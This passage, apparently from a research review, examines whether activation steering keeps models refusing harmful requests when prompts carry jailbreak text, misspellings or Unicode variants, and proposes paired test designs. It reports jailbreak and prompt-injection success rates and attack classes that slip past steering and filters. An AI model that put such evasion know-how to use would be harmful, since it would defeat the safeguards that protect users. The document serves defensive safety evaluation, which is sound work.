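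| Model | Harmless questions answered, before → after steering | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Across all 20 combinations of method and model, safety on plain harmful requests changed by −0.10 to +0.05. With jailbreak text, it fell in every combination, by 0.05 to 0.30, so an operator who checked only plain requests would have missed most of the drop.

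To find out why, Goyal and Daumé compared activations at the last token in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. They projected each activation onto the two directions in which the activations varied most. Harmful requests with jailbreak text lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that moves the model towards answering harmless requests therefore also moves it towards answering harmful ones with jailbreak text.

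This account is plausible, but it covers one layer of one model, and two numbers can miss differences in the thousands of others. The logit gap suggests a related explanation. Suppose steering lowers every gap by 4 points. A plain harmful request that starts at 9 drops to 5, which still favours refusal. If a jailbreak has already lowered the gap to 2, the same steering takes it to −2 and the answer changes.

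Li, Wu and Liu found that fragmented words also shrink the gap. Steering a model towards compliance could therefore make character variants more effective, even if the model looks safe on plain text. Goyal and Daumé's results make this likely but do not show it, because their jailbreaks added text without changing the spelling.

Vectors made for purposes unrelated to refusal can have the same side effect. Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and openness. Qwen2.5-14B gave unsafe answers to 4% of harmful requests without steering and to 42% when they steered it towards "self-awareness". Adding a simple jailbreak template raised the rate to 80%. This is an extreme case, as steering without a jailbreak template usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points.

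The best predictor of the effect was the angle between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction. Vectors pointing away from refusal made jailbreaks more successful, and vectors pointing towards it made them less so. With one template, the angle explained at least 85% of the variation for five of the models, but only 2% for the smallest. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction shrank the effect on jailbreaks, which is evidence that this part causes the effect.

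There is some hope for steering as a defence, because some vectors in the same study lowered attack success by up to 50 percentage points. A drop that large is possible only if at least half of the attacks succeeded without steering, so steering can still strengthen refusal against prompts that are good at weakening it.

### A case in which steering survived rewording

The best evidence that steering can still work when the prompt changes comes from the logic problems. Valentino and colleagues asked models whether a conclusion follows from two premises, regardless of its content. Models often accept an invalid argument because its conclusion sounds true, or reject a valid one because it sounds absurd. They made a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones.

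In Llama 3.2 1B, steering raised accuracy from 58.2% to 73.6% and cut the content effect from 44.0 to 6.4 percentage points. The content effect measures how much accuracy varies with the plausibility and validity of the argument.

The team then had GPT-4.5 reword the instructions, or write new ones from five worked examples. They kept the vectors made with the original instructions and picked a new version at random for each test. Steering was about as effective as before in Llama 3.2 1B, and the pattern was similar in other models.

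This doesn't contradict the results of Ding and colleagues, because the two tests used different conditions. Valentino and colleagues tried a range of strengths and found that the best one varied somewhat with the wording. Their result shows that a useful strength still exists after rewording, but not that an operator who had fixed the strength beforehand would have kept the full benefit. Reworded instructions also still use ordinary words with their usual tokens.

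Steering at the wrong strength can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) steered Qwen3-4B to answer English prompts in Chinese and succeeded on 99.1% of 580 prompts. At strengths up to 30, the steering also widened the gap in favour of refusing harmful requests, but at 50 that gap was about half its usual size. The method worked on only 3 of the 19 models they tried, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

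### What misspelled words reveal about refusal

The main experiment in the same paper uses altered spelling to study refusal inside the model. Liu, Li and Wu, the Palo Alto Networks team that also studied how fragmentation weakens refusal, compared how neurons (single units within a layer) in Qwen3-4B responded to plain and misspelled versions of 16 harmful requests. From this comparison, they singled out 50 of the model's 350,208 feed-forward neurons. All 50 are in layers 29 to 35 of 36, almost the same layers where the team's earlier work found the loss of the refusal signal in a Qwen-3 model.

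Disabling the 50 neurons reduced the logit gap by 57% on 200 other harmful requests, while disabling 50 random ones hardly changed it. On 520 harmful requests, disabling the 50 neurons also changed the form of 80% of answers, but the model complied with only 3 requests, each time with a disclaimer. Most often it replaced its standard refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. The neurons seem to control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse.

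Another count in the paper is hard to reconcile with this. The model at first refused 14 of the original 16 requests, and the team reports that it complied with 12 of those 14 when they disabled the same neurons. A looser definition of compliance might explain the difference, since this count used answers of at most 60 tokens, and a model that begins with a warning may not appear to refuse.

Disabling neurons removes part of the model's processing and adds no direction, so it isn't steering. But in one check that comes close to a repair, the team gave the model the misspelled requests and set the 50 neurons to the values they had for the plain versions. The gap returned to 108% of its original size. So a small change to the activations can fully restore the first-word preference for refusal on misspelled text, at least in this model.

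An operator couldn't use this repair directly, because it requires the activations for the correctly spelled request, and an operator who had that request could send it to the model instead. A steering vector would have to make the same repair with one direction for all prompts, and the check doesn't show whether any single direction can.

### The missing test

A limited search found no published study that steers a model on prompts with Unicode variants or fragmented words and compares its answers with the unsteered model's. Such a study may exist, but none of the steering research described here makes this comparison. Goyal and Daumé used jailbreak text in ordinary spelling, Valentino and colleagues reworded instructions, and Ding and colleagues used an encoding that their models may not have been able to read. Liu, Li and Wu used misspelled words, but only to find neurons and restore their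 values.

The outcome is also hard to predict from these studies because steering and misspelling may act at different layers. Cheng and colleagues got their best refusal vectors from layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B, all near the middle of the model. In Qwen3-4B, the neurons that responded to misspelling are near the end. If fragmentation disrupts refusal after the layer where the system adds the vector, it could weaken the vector's effect too. Alternatively, the vector could be strong enough to make up for the lost signal.

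## Do filter failures justify testing steering on perturbed prompts?

The argument for running the missing test, in which researchers steer a model on altered prompts, has four premises:

1. Guardrails in use have failed on character variants.
2. Researchers propose steering as a safety control, and a steered model would receive the same altered text.
3. The effect of steering depends on activations, and character variants move them.
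4. Results on plain prompts don't establish results on altered ones.

The guardrail failures are well documented. Hackett and colleagues measured average evasion rates ranging from 20% to 88% on prompt injections. The other premises need more support.

### Steering as a proposed defence

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, use steering to make models refuse jailbreaks. The usual method adds the same refusal vector to every prompt. AlphaSteer calculates a vector from the activation itself:

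h' = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength and Δ is a learned weight matrix. The team fitted Δ so that Δh is close to the refusal vector for malicious prompts and close to zero for harmless ones. To keep Δh small for harmless prompts, they collected activations from about 14,000 of them and restricted Δ to directions in which those activations have almost no component. AlphaSteer raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on prompts from seven kinds of jailbreak from just under half to about 92%.

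Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, a study from Microsoft Azure, defends AI agents against instructions hidden in the emails, web pages and documents they retrieve. He looks for a direction d that makes a model treat retrieved text as an instruction, then subtracts it from the activation of every token in that text:

h' = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here α is the strength, and σ is the typical spread of activations along d. The rest of the formula restores the activation's original length, so the edit changes only its direction. Across five open models, attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 10% to 49% of the time without the defence and 0.6% to 7.9% with it. The models kept 93% to 100% of their performance on harmless tasks. The figure for gpt-oss-20b was 94% after Russinovich converted unusual Unicode spaces and dashes in its answers to ordinary ones, and 85% before.

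Altered text could reach both defences by different routes. AlphaSteer acts on the user's prompt, which anyone can respell. CounterSteer acts on retrieved text, which could include an invisible instruction like the one in the calendar invitation that misled Gemini. CounterSteer doesn't edit the user's message, so an operator can't use its results to predict how steering would handle a respelled request typed into the chat.

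### What happens when the activation moves

Under AlphaSteer's formula, altered text could weaken steering. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for the topic and one for a harm signal. Δ ignores the topic and multiplies the harm signal by 1.5 to get the push towards refusal. A harmless question at (3, 0) gets no push, and a plain harmful request at (2, 4) gets a push of 6. If respelling the request lowers its harm signal to 1, the push falls to 1.5. Steering then weakens on the same prompts where the model's own refusal weakens.

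Whether real variants do this is much less certain. David and colleagues showed that ordinary typos rotate activations, but they tested probes, not steering, and an activation can rotate a long way without losing any of its harm signal.

Sheng and colleagues come closest to running the missing test, because they compared steered and unsteered answers to prompts with their letters or words in reverse order. The table gives the share of harmful prompts refused at each steering strength. AdvPrompter is a tool that writes jailbreaks in natural language.

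| Steering strength | AdvPrompter | Three sets of reversed text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0% to 15% |
| 0.45 | 100% | 18% to 88% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

An operator who chose the steering strength from the AdvPrompter results could have stopped at 0.1, which had no effect on the reversed prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, Sheng and colleagues use 0.5, which works on both kinds of prompt. These results are good evidence that success on one kind of prompt doesn't establish success on another.

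It is weaker evidence about spelling, because the two kinds of prompt use different jailbreak techniques and the table has no plain versions of the reversed prompts. The judge model also had to label every answer either "reject" or "jailbreak", so an answer based on a misreading of a reversed request may have counted as a jailbreak.

### A filter is not the steered model

A classifier's failure is weak evidence that steering will fail, because the classifier is a different model, often with another tokeniser and much less training. Russinovich has evidence that steering can work when a classifier fails. He tested gpt-oss-20b against an attacker that rewrote its injections against each defence for up to six rounds. The attacks succeeded 67% of the time with no defence, nearly as often with Meta's Prompt Guard 2 as a filter, and 17.5% of the time with CounterSteer.

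The objection is right about vulnerability, but filter failures also affect which prompts the model receives. Suppose attackers send 900 plain harmful prompts and 100 altered ones, and a filter catches 90% of the plain prompts and 30% of the altered ones. The model then receives 90 plain prompts and 70 altered ones, so the altered share rises from 10% of what the attackers sent to 44% of what gets through. A steering study that uses only plain prompts therefore tests the kind that the filter mostly removes.

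This reply assumes that attackers use character variants. They used them against email filters in the phishing campaign that Microsoft found, but there is still no confirmed case of a character variant making a deployed assistant harm a user.

### Steering that is always on

A system that steers on every prompt doesn't have to recognise harmful ones. Sheng and colleagues tested this design by applying their refusal vector on every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B then refused every prompt in all seven jailbreak sets, including one of coded requests. Without steering, it had refused none of the coded requests.

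But steering also cut the share of XSTest questions the model answered from 92% to 4%, even though these questions are harmless and only sound dangerous. Its maths scores fell less, from 81% to 65% on one set of problems and from 45% to 37% on another. An operator can't use a defence like that, which is why researchers make the steering depend on the prompt. AlphaSteer brought the share of harmless questions answered back to 91%, but it refused only 63% of the coded requests.

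Conditional steering depends more explicitly on recognition, and its trigger can misfire on unfamiliar text. When Sheng and colleagues compared CAST with their own method, it scored 0% on two sets of maths problems with all three models because its trigger treated the problems as harmful. They may not have tuned CAST as well as its developers would have, but the result still shows that a trigger can fail badly on harmless prompts.

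CounterSteer is a stronger case for the objection, since it applies a constant edit and still leaves the model useful. Russinovich writes that there is "no detection decision to evade", but adds that always-on steering isn't unconditional, because a fixed strength still sets a level of sensitivity. One class of attack leaves the agent's tool call legitimate but changes a detail in it, such as who receives a payment. A search over 24 mild wordings got at least one such attack through on 13 of 18 test cases. Single attempts worked 30% of the time with the defence and 71% without it.

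Russinovich also checked whether an attacker could weaken the edit by making activations longer, since subtracting a fixed amount changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one. Lengthening them by 25% made some attacks work again, but the text he tried lengthened them by only about 1%. Typos pose a different problem because they change an activation's direction but hardly affect its length. His list of unmeasured attacks includes text written to have little component along the steering direction.

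Always-on steering therefore leaves no trigger to target, but altered text still matters. If the steering still works on altered prompts, the author also has to show that it doesn't work by refusing everything that looks odd. The harmless prompts used to compute AlphaSteer's Δ came from ordinary datasets, so a harmless question full of typos might fall outside the region where the steering is zero.

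### Cleaning the text first

One objection is that an operator could clean prompts before the model receives them. This objection holds when cleaning restores the exact original. If a program deletes a zero-width space from "lower", the steered model receives the plain word, and there is no perturbation left to test.

Cleaning does not remove other changes, such as the spaces inside words in the tests by Li, Wu and Liu. A language model could repair the text instead. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, had models rewrite noisy instructions before answering them. ChatGPT could recover the instructions from several kinds of noise, but the open models tested, which included Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, had much more trouble. Newer open models may do better.

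A rewriting step also takes time and can change a user's meaning. An author who relies on one should treat it as part of the defence and still test steering on its output, although this makes the test smaller.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of altered prompts can make a defence look stronger than it is. When Sheng and colleagues added the plain refusal vector to Llama-3.1-8B, the model refused 100% of a ready-made set of prompts from GCG, a method that appends an optimised string to a request. When they instead ran GCG for 200 steps with full access to the steered model, the refusal rate fell to 79.5%. The unsteered model refused about 58% in both tests. With AlphaSteer, the refusal rate fell only from 97% to 95.5%.

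Russinovich calls evaluation against attackers who know the defence the accepted standard for this kind of work. A fixed test is still worth running first because it takes little effort, and failure on a handful of ordinary respellings is enough to show that steering is fragile, without an adaptive attacker. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that steering is robust.

Fixed tests don't always miss much, either. The adaptive attacker reached a 17.5% success rate against CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b, but its starting texts had already reached 14.7%.

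### Studies that make no safety claim

Many researchers use steering for other purposes, such as changing a model's style or making it reason better. Valentino and colleagues steered models to judge logical arguments by their form. Readers can believe that result without knowing how a respelled jailbreak affects it, and requiring a security test in every steering study would waste effort.

Deploying the vector raises a safety question, even if the research that produced it did not. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that steering towards unrelated traits can weaken refusal, so a company that ships a "friendlier" model may also be shipping one that refuses fewer harmful requests.

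### The case from ordinary typing errors

Real users misspell things, which is a simpler reason to test steering on misspelled prompts because it doesn't depend on attackers or guardrails. According to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), the few studies that had tested language models on misspellings all found a drop in performance.

We know less about how often this matters than a much-repeated figure suggests. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 examine 500 inputs from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared, and it found typing errors, grammatical mistakes or unrelated content in more than 40% of them. David and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues for the claim that over 40% of real inputs contain typographical errors or grammatical noise, but the original figure also includes unrelated content.

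The share of inputs with misspelled words is probably well below 40%, because that figure also includes unrelated content, which isn't a typing error, and grammatical mistakes such as "he go", which leave every word with its usual tokens. The sampling error is only about 4 points either way, but people who share their conversations may not be typical users, and GPT-4 may have mislabelled some inputs.

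Even a 10% share would be enough for this argument, since a company that steers every answer would then be steering many misspelled prompts. But a drop in general performance doesn't show that steering works less well. If typos lower the steered and unsteered scores by the same amount, the effect of steering is unchanged.

Typing errors and filter failures also justify different tests. Real users leave out letters and hit neighbouring keys, so an author can cite typing errors to justify testing steering on prompts with those mistakes. But users rarely put a Cyrillic о in an English word or a zero-width space in the middle of one. To justify testing lookalikes and invisible characters, an author has to cite evidence that attackers use them and guardrails miss them.

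### Who has to run the test

What an author must test depends on which inputs the claim covers.

| Claim | Is a test on altered text required? |
|---|---|
| Steering protects a model against jailbreaks | Yes, and with an attacker who adapts |
| Steering protects an agent from instructions in retrieved text | Yes, with the changes made in that text |
| Steering works reliably for a product's ordinary users | Yes for typing errors, no for Unicode variants |
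| A direction inside the model represents harm or refusal | No, but it would show whether the direction follows meaning or familiar tokens |
| Steering improves style or reasoning on a benchmark | No, though it may be useful before deployment |

Sheng and colleagues fall under the first row because they claim broad safety improvements against adversarial inputs. Their coded and reversed prompts meet part of the requirement, but they would still need to test lookalike and invisible characters, respaced words, and harmless prompts altered in the same ways. Russinovich falls under the second row. His adaptive tests go further than most, but they mainly vary the wording of an injection or add optimised text to it.

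The weakest premise is that character variants move the activations that steering depends on. The variants clearly move some activations, but the best measurements come from ordinary typos, and nobody has shown that this makes steering less effective. David and colleagues suggest investigating whether typos push activations in a common direction. If they do, and that direction has little to do with refusal, steering may be quite robust.

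Authors still need to run the test despite that uncertainty, because the test is how they would resolve it. Anyone who claims protection against inputs that nobody has tried would need to test those inputs even if every guardrail worked. The filter failures make the test more urgent and help authors choose which variants to try first.

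## How should a perturbed-prompt steering test be built and read?

A test of steering on altered text has to separate the effect of the steering vector from the effect of the spelling. In a paired design, the same model gets every request four times: clean without steering, clean with steering, altered without steering, and altered with steering. Without the altered, unsteered answers, an author can't tell whether the vector stopped working or the model was already refusing less.

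The experimenter should settle everything else before looking at any results, including the vector, the layer, the variant classes, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. They should choose the steering strength using separate clean prompts and then keep it fixed, as in the tests by Ding and colleagues.

The sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts, should match that of the intended product. Anthropic's statistical guide *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering it to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

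### What each control rules out

A change in the steering gain can have causes other than a weaker or stronger vector. Each control tests one of them.

| Control | Rival explanation | Result that would support the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests with the same alterations | Steering makes the model refuse anything that looks odd | The model refuses more altered harmless requests too |
| Changes to neutral words only | Any disturbance of the prompt has this effect | The gain changes as much as with safety-related words |
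| Unicode changes that leave words whole | Unusual characters matter, not split words | The gain changes as much as with split words |
| Comprehension check | The model can't read the text | The gain disappears only on prompts the model misreads |
| Random vector of the same length | Any push on the activations has this effect | The random vector gives a similar gain |

The harmless requests should include both ordinary questions and ones that sound dangerous. Suppose steering raises the refusal rate from 60% to 70% on altered harmful requests and from 5% to 25% on altered harmless ones. The vector is then making the model more likely to refuse oddly spelled requests in general, without making it better at recognising harm.

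For the neutral-word control, the experimenter should change as many characters and add about as many tokens as in the safety-related words. Otherwise the comparison can't separate the effect of which words were changed from the effect of how much they were changed.

For the Unicode control, researchers should use the model's own tokeniser to check that each word stayed whole. Li and colleagues listed in advance three results that could have refuted their account of refusal, one of them from a comparison of this kind. Researchers running steering studies should also write down beforehand which outcome would count against them.

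A comprehension check needs a known chance level. The author can show the model an altered request with four plain descriptions of its topic and have it pick one, so that guessing gives 25%. The author can then report the gain separately for the requests the model understood. The author should select those requests using the unsteered model's answers, because otherwise any request the model misunderstood due to steering would be excluded from the count. Repeating the check with steering on would measure how much the vector damages comprehension.

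### The gain and its margin of error

Let R be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The two gains and their difference are

G_clean = R(clean, steered) − R(clean, unsteered)

G_altered = R(altered, steered) − R(altered, unsteered)

D = G_altered − G_clean

In a hypothetical test with 200 requests, steering raises refusal from 90% to 98% on clean prompts and from 60% to 70% on altered ones. The gains are 8 and 10 points, so D is 2 points. The steered model still fails to refuse 60 of the altered requests (30%), compared with 4 of the clean ones (2%). This result fits the claim that steering keeps its effect on altered text, but it contradicts the claim that the steered model is as safe on altered text as on clean text.

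The gains in points also don't account for how much room each condition had to improve. The unsteered model failed to refuse only 20 clean requests, so the gain there couldn't exceed 10 points. Steering repaired a net 16 of those 20 failures, or 80%. On altered prompts it repaired a net 20 of 80, or 25%. A paper should report both the gain in points and the share of failures repaired, because steering looks slightly better on altered text by the first measure and much worse by the second.

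If the four refusal rates came from independent samples, the 95% margin of error for D would be

1.96 × √[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 200] = 0.104

or about 10 points. The true difference could then be anywhere from −8 to +12 points, which says almost nothing about whether altered text weakens steering.

Pairing uses the fact that the same requests appear in all four conditions. Count a refusal as 1 and anything else as 0, and compute for each request

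d = (altered, steered − altered, unsteered) − (clean, steered − clean, unsteered)

D is the average of d, and its margin is 1.96 times the standard deviation of d divided by √200. Suppose steering turns 16 clean and 20 altered requests into refusals, including 8 requests that change in both spellings, and never does the opposite. Then d is +1 for 12 requests, −1 for 8 and 0 for the other 180. The average is still 2 points, but the margin falls to 4.4 points.

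The margin shrinks because requests differ in difficulty. A request that the model refuses in all four conditions has a d of 0 and adds almost no noise. Pairing would help less if steering also often turned refusals into answers. For example, if 30 altered requests changed towards refusal, 10 changed away from it, and none of these overlapped with the 16 clean changes, the margin would be 7.3 points.

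According to Miller, pairing helps when comparing two conditions whose scores are correlated. If the scores have equal variance, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

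Pairing also reduces the number of requests needed. In the example, narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 960 requests with pairing, or about 5,400 with independent samples.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the gains are equal. An author who wants to claim that steering keeps its effect should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, say 5 points. The paired interval, from −2.4 to +6.4, rules out a loss that large, but the independent one doesn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests for this purpose and adds a null test that compares two samples from the same model. In a steering study, the author could run the unsteered model twice and check that the "gain" between the runs is close to zero.

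Testing 200 requests in five classes of variant produces 1,000 altered prompts, but the results are not independent, because a request that is easy to refuse in one spelling is often easy to refuse in another. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping shrank the standard error on one reading test to a third of its correct size. *A Calibrated Instrument* handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, and the same approach works for spellings.

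### Refusal words or harmful answers?

The calculation above counts refusals, which a program can detect by searching for phrases such as "I can't help", but this method can be badly misleading on altered text. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three open models. Translating the requests into languages with little training data had the highest success rate when success meant the absence of a refusal phrase (96.0%) and the lowest when a judge model scored the answers for harm (2.7%). A review of 50 of the answers from one model found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English. A model that receives a misspelled request may likewise just correct the spelling.

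The choice of measure can also change the result of a control. Li and colleagues compared changes to safety-related words with changes to neutral words. They found a difference when they measured refusal phrases, but when a judge scored the answers for harm, the difference appeared in only four of the six models.

Each answer therefore needs one of three labels: refusal, harmful answer, or neither. "Neither" covers misreadings, requests for clarification and useless replies. A refusal without the standard wording still counts as a refusal, since steering can change how a model words a refusal without making it comply.

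Judge models make mistakes too, and those mistakes can create a false difference between conditions. If a judge catches a share t of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others, and the true harmful share is a, it reports on average

measured share = t × a + f × (1 − a)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Microsoft researchers, describes two models that each give harmful answers half the time. A judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly, but its error rates differ between the models. It flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The measured harmful shares are therefore 46% and 60%, although the true share is 50% for both.

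In a steering test, the vector may change the style of the answers and altered prompts may produce garbled ones, so a judge's error rates could differ across the four conditions. If the rates are the same in all four, the measured change in the share of harmful answers equals the true change multiplied by t − f, where t is the share of harmful answers the judge flags and f is the share of harmless answers it flags. With t at 76% and f at 16%, a true reduction of 10 points is measured as 6. If the rates differ, the test can show a gain even when there is none.

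Li and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. They had three judge models label 50 answers from Llama-3.1-8B before preference training and 50 after it. The judges' estimates for the trained model differed by up to 18 points. The share of harmful or partly harmful answers fell after training by 10, 6 and 4 points according to the individual judges, but rose by 4 points by majority vote. A difference as small as that between gains of 8 and 10 points could easily depend on the judge.

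Adding judges doesn't solve this, because they can share the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models with human labels on answers to several kinds of attack and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. But people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. The comparison therefore leaves out plain refusals, which are easier to judge, and can't be used to measure how many harmful answers the flagging judge missed.

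An author should therefore have people label a random sample from each of the four conditions, including answers that the judge passed, and estimate t and f separately for each condition. The labellers should see the request in its original spelling, as they did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and shouldn't know whether the model was steered. Judge models should also get the original request and the whole answer. Li and colleagues instead shortened both the requests and the answers, and sent them to the judge ten at a time.

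### How many attempts, and by what kind of attacker?

A model that refuses a request once may answer it on a later attempt. Llama 2 refused all 50 unchanged requests in the main test by Nguyen and colleagues. When the team sent each one 100 times, every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and the judge found a harmful answer for half of them. Clean prompts therefore need as many attempts as altered ones. If the model gets one clean version and 50 altered versions of each request, some of the apparent effect of spelling comes from the extra attempts.

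Chouldechova and colleagues found how large that effect can be. They sampled 50 answers to each of 160 plain requests from Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer was judged a success. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best method reached 88% and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between their results is uncertain.

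The number of attempts can reverse a ranking of models. In the safety-related-word test by Li and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B omitted a refusal phrase less often than Mistral-7B when each prompt had one altered version (10% against 18%), but more often when each had up to 200 (83% against 74%).

An author can report two measures from the same answers. The average share of attempts that produce a harmful answer shows how often a typical attempt succeeds, and repeated sampling makes it more precise. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer shows how often a persistent attacker succeeds, but the judge's false alarms can inflate it. With 50 attempts per request, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would flag at least one answer for about 40% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that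 repeatedly makes random changes to a prompt's characters. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the team corrected for the judge's false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

All of this can use a fixed set of alterations, which makes the four conditions easy to compare. A claim of protection also needs a test with an attacker who learns from the model's answers. *STEERPROBE* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested three steering defences in models that take both images and text. Harmful answers rose from an average of 7.4% on the original inputs to 18.4% when the team used feedback from separate requests to choose rewordings. The test changed wording and images, not characters.

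The adaptive attacker should get the same number of queries against the unsteered model as against the steered one. Otherwise it's unclear how much protection steering adds. Results from fixed and adaptive prompts should stay separate, because an average would depend on how many prompts of each kind the test included.

### Which prompts should the vector come from?

A steering vector built from clean prompts tests what happens when an operator deploys an existing method and users type something unexpected. Researchers should also build a vector from a mix of clean and altered prompts to find out whether the weakness is easy to fix. Both vectors need the same number of examples and the same rule for choosing the steering strength. Otherwise, the mixed vector could perform better just because it had more data.

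The mixture has to include altered versions of both harmful and harmless requests. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for harm and one for odd spelling. A clean harmful request gives (5, 0), an altered harmful request gives (4, 3), and a clean harmless request gives (1, 0). If only the harmful examples include altered text, their average is (4.5, 1.5), and subtracting the harmless average gives a vector of (3.5, 1.5), which partly represents odd spelling. Adding an equal number of altered harmless requests at (1, 3) changes the harmless average to (1, 1.5), and the vector becomes (3.5, 0).

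The mixed vector also needs a test on a class of variant that wasn't used to build it. With five classes, a researcher can build the vector from four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each class has been left out once. No request used to build a vector should appear in the test in any spelling.

If the mixed vector works better than the clean one on the held-out classes, altered prompts probably share a direction that the clean examples didn't capture. If it works better only on the classes it was built from, it is fitted to those particular alterations, and an attacker could switch to another. If it doesn't help at all, the model may be losing the refusal signal after the layer where the system adds the vector. Testing a later layer would help check this.

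### What to publish and what to withhold

Readers can check most of a steering test without seeing any harmful prompts. The paper should describe the classes of variant in general terms and give refusal and harm rates for all four conditions, calculated over all requests. For each class, it should also give the average number of tokens before and after the change, and the tokeniser version, so that readers can check whether the changes split words.

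Readers can't recompute a paired margin from the rates alone. If each request gets one yes-or-no result under each of the four conditions, it falls into one of 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Publishing the number of requests in each pattern lets them calculate both gains, their difference and the paired margin for that class.

Researchers should publish the scoring code, the judge model's name and its exact instructions, because *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the model and the instructions. They should also report the steering layer, steering strength, temperature and number of attempts.

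The author should withhold the altered prompts that succeeded, any code that searches for them, and the harmful answers. Li and colleagues similarly withhold individual answers while releasing their training code and aggregate results. But their paper prints several altered harmful prompts in full, and readers don't need those prompts to check the rates.

If the answers are withheld, outsiders can't check them for labelling errors. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the logged data from earlier studies wasn't detailed enough to reanalyse. A reasonable compromise is to keep complete logs and share them privately with the model's developer and with researchers who agree to protect them. The altered harmless prompts and their answers can be published in full, so that anyone can check how the author altered the text and scored the results.
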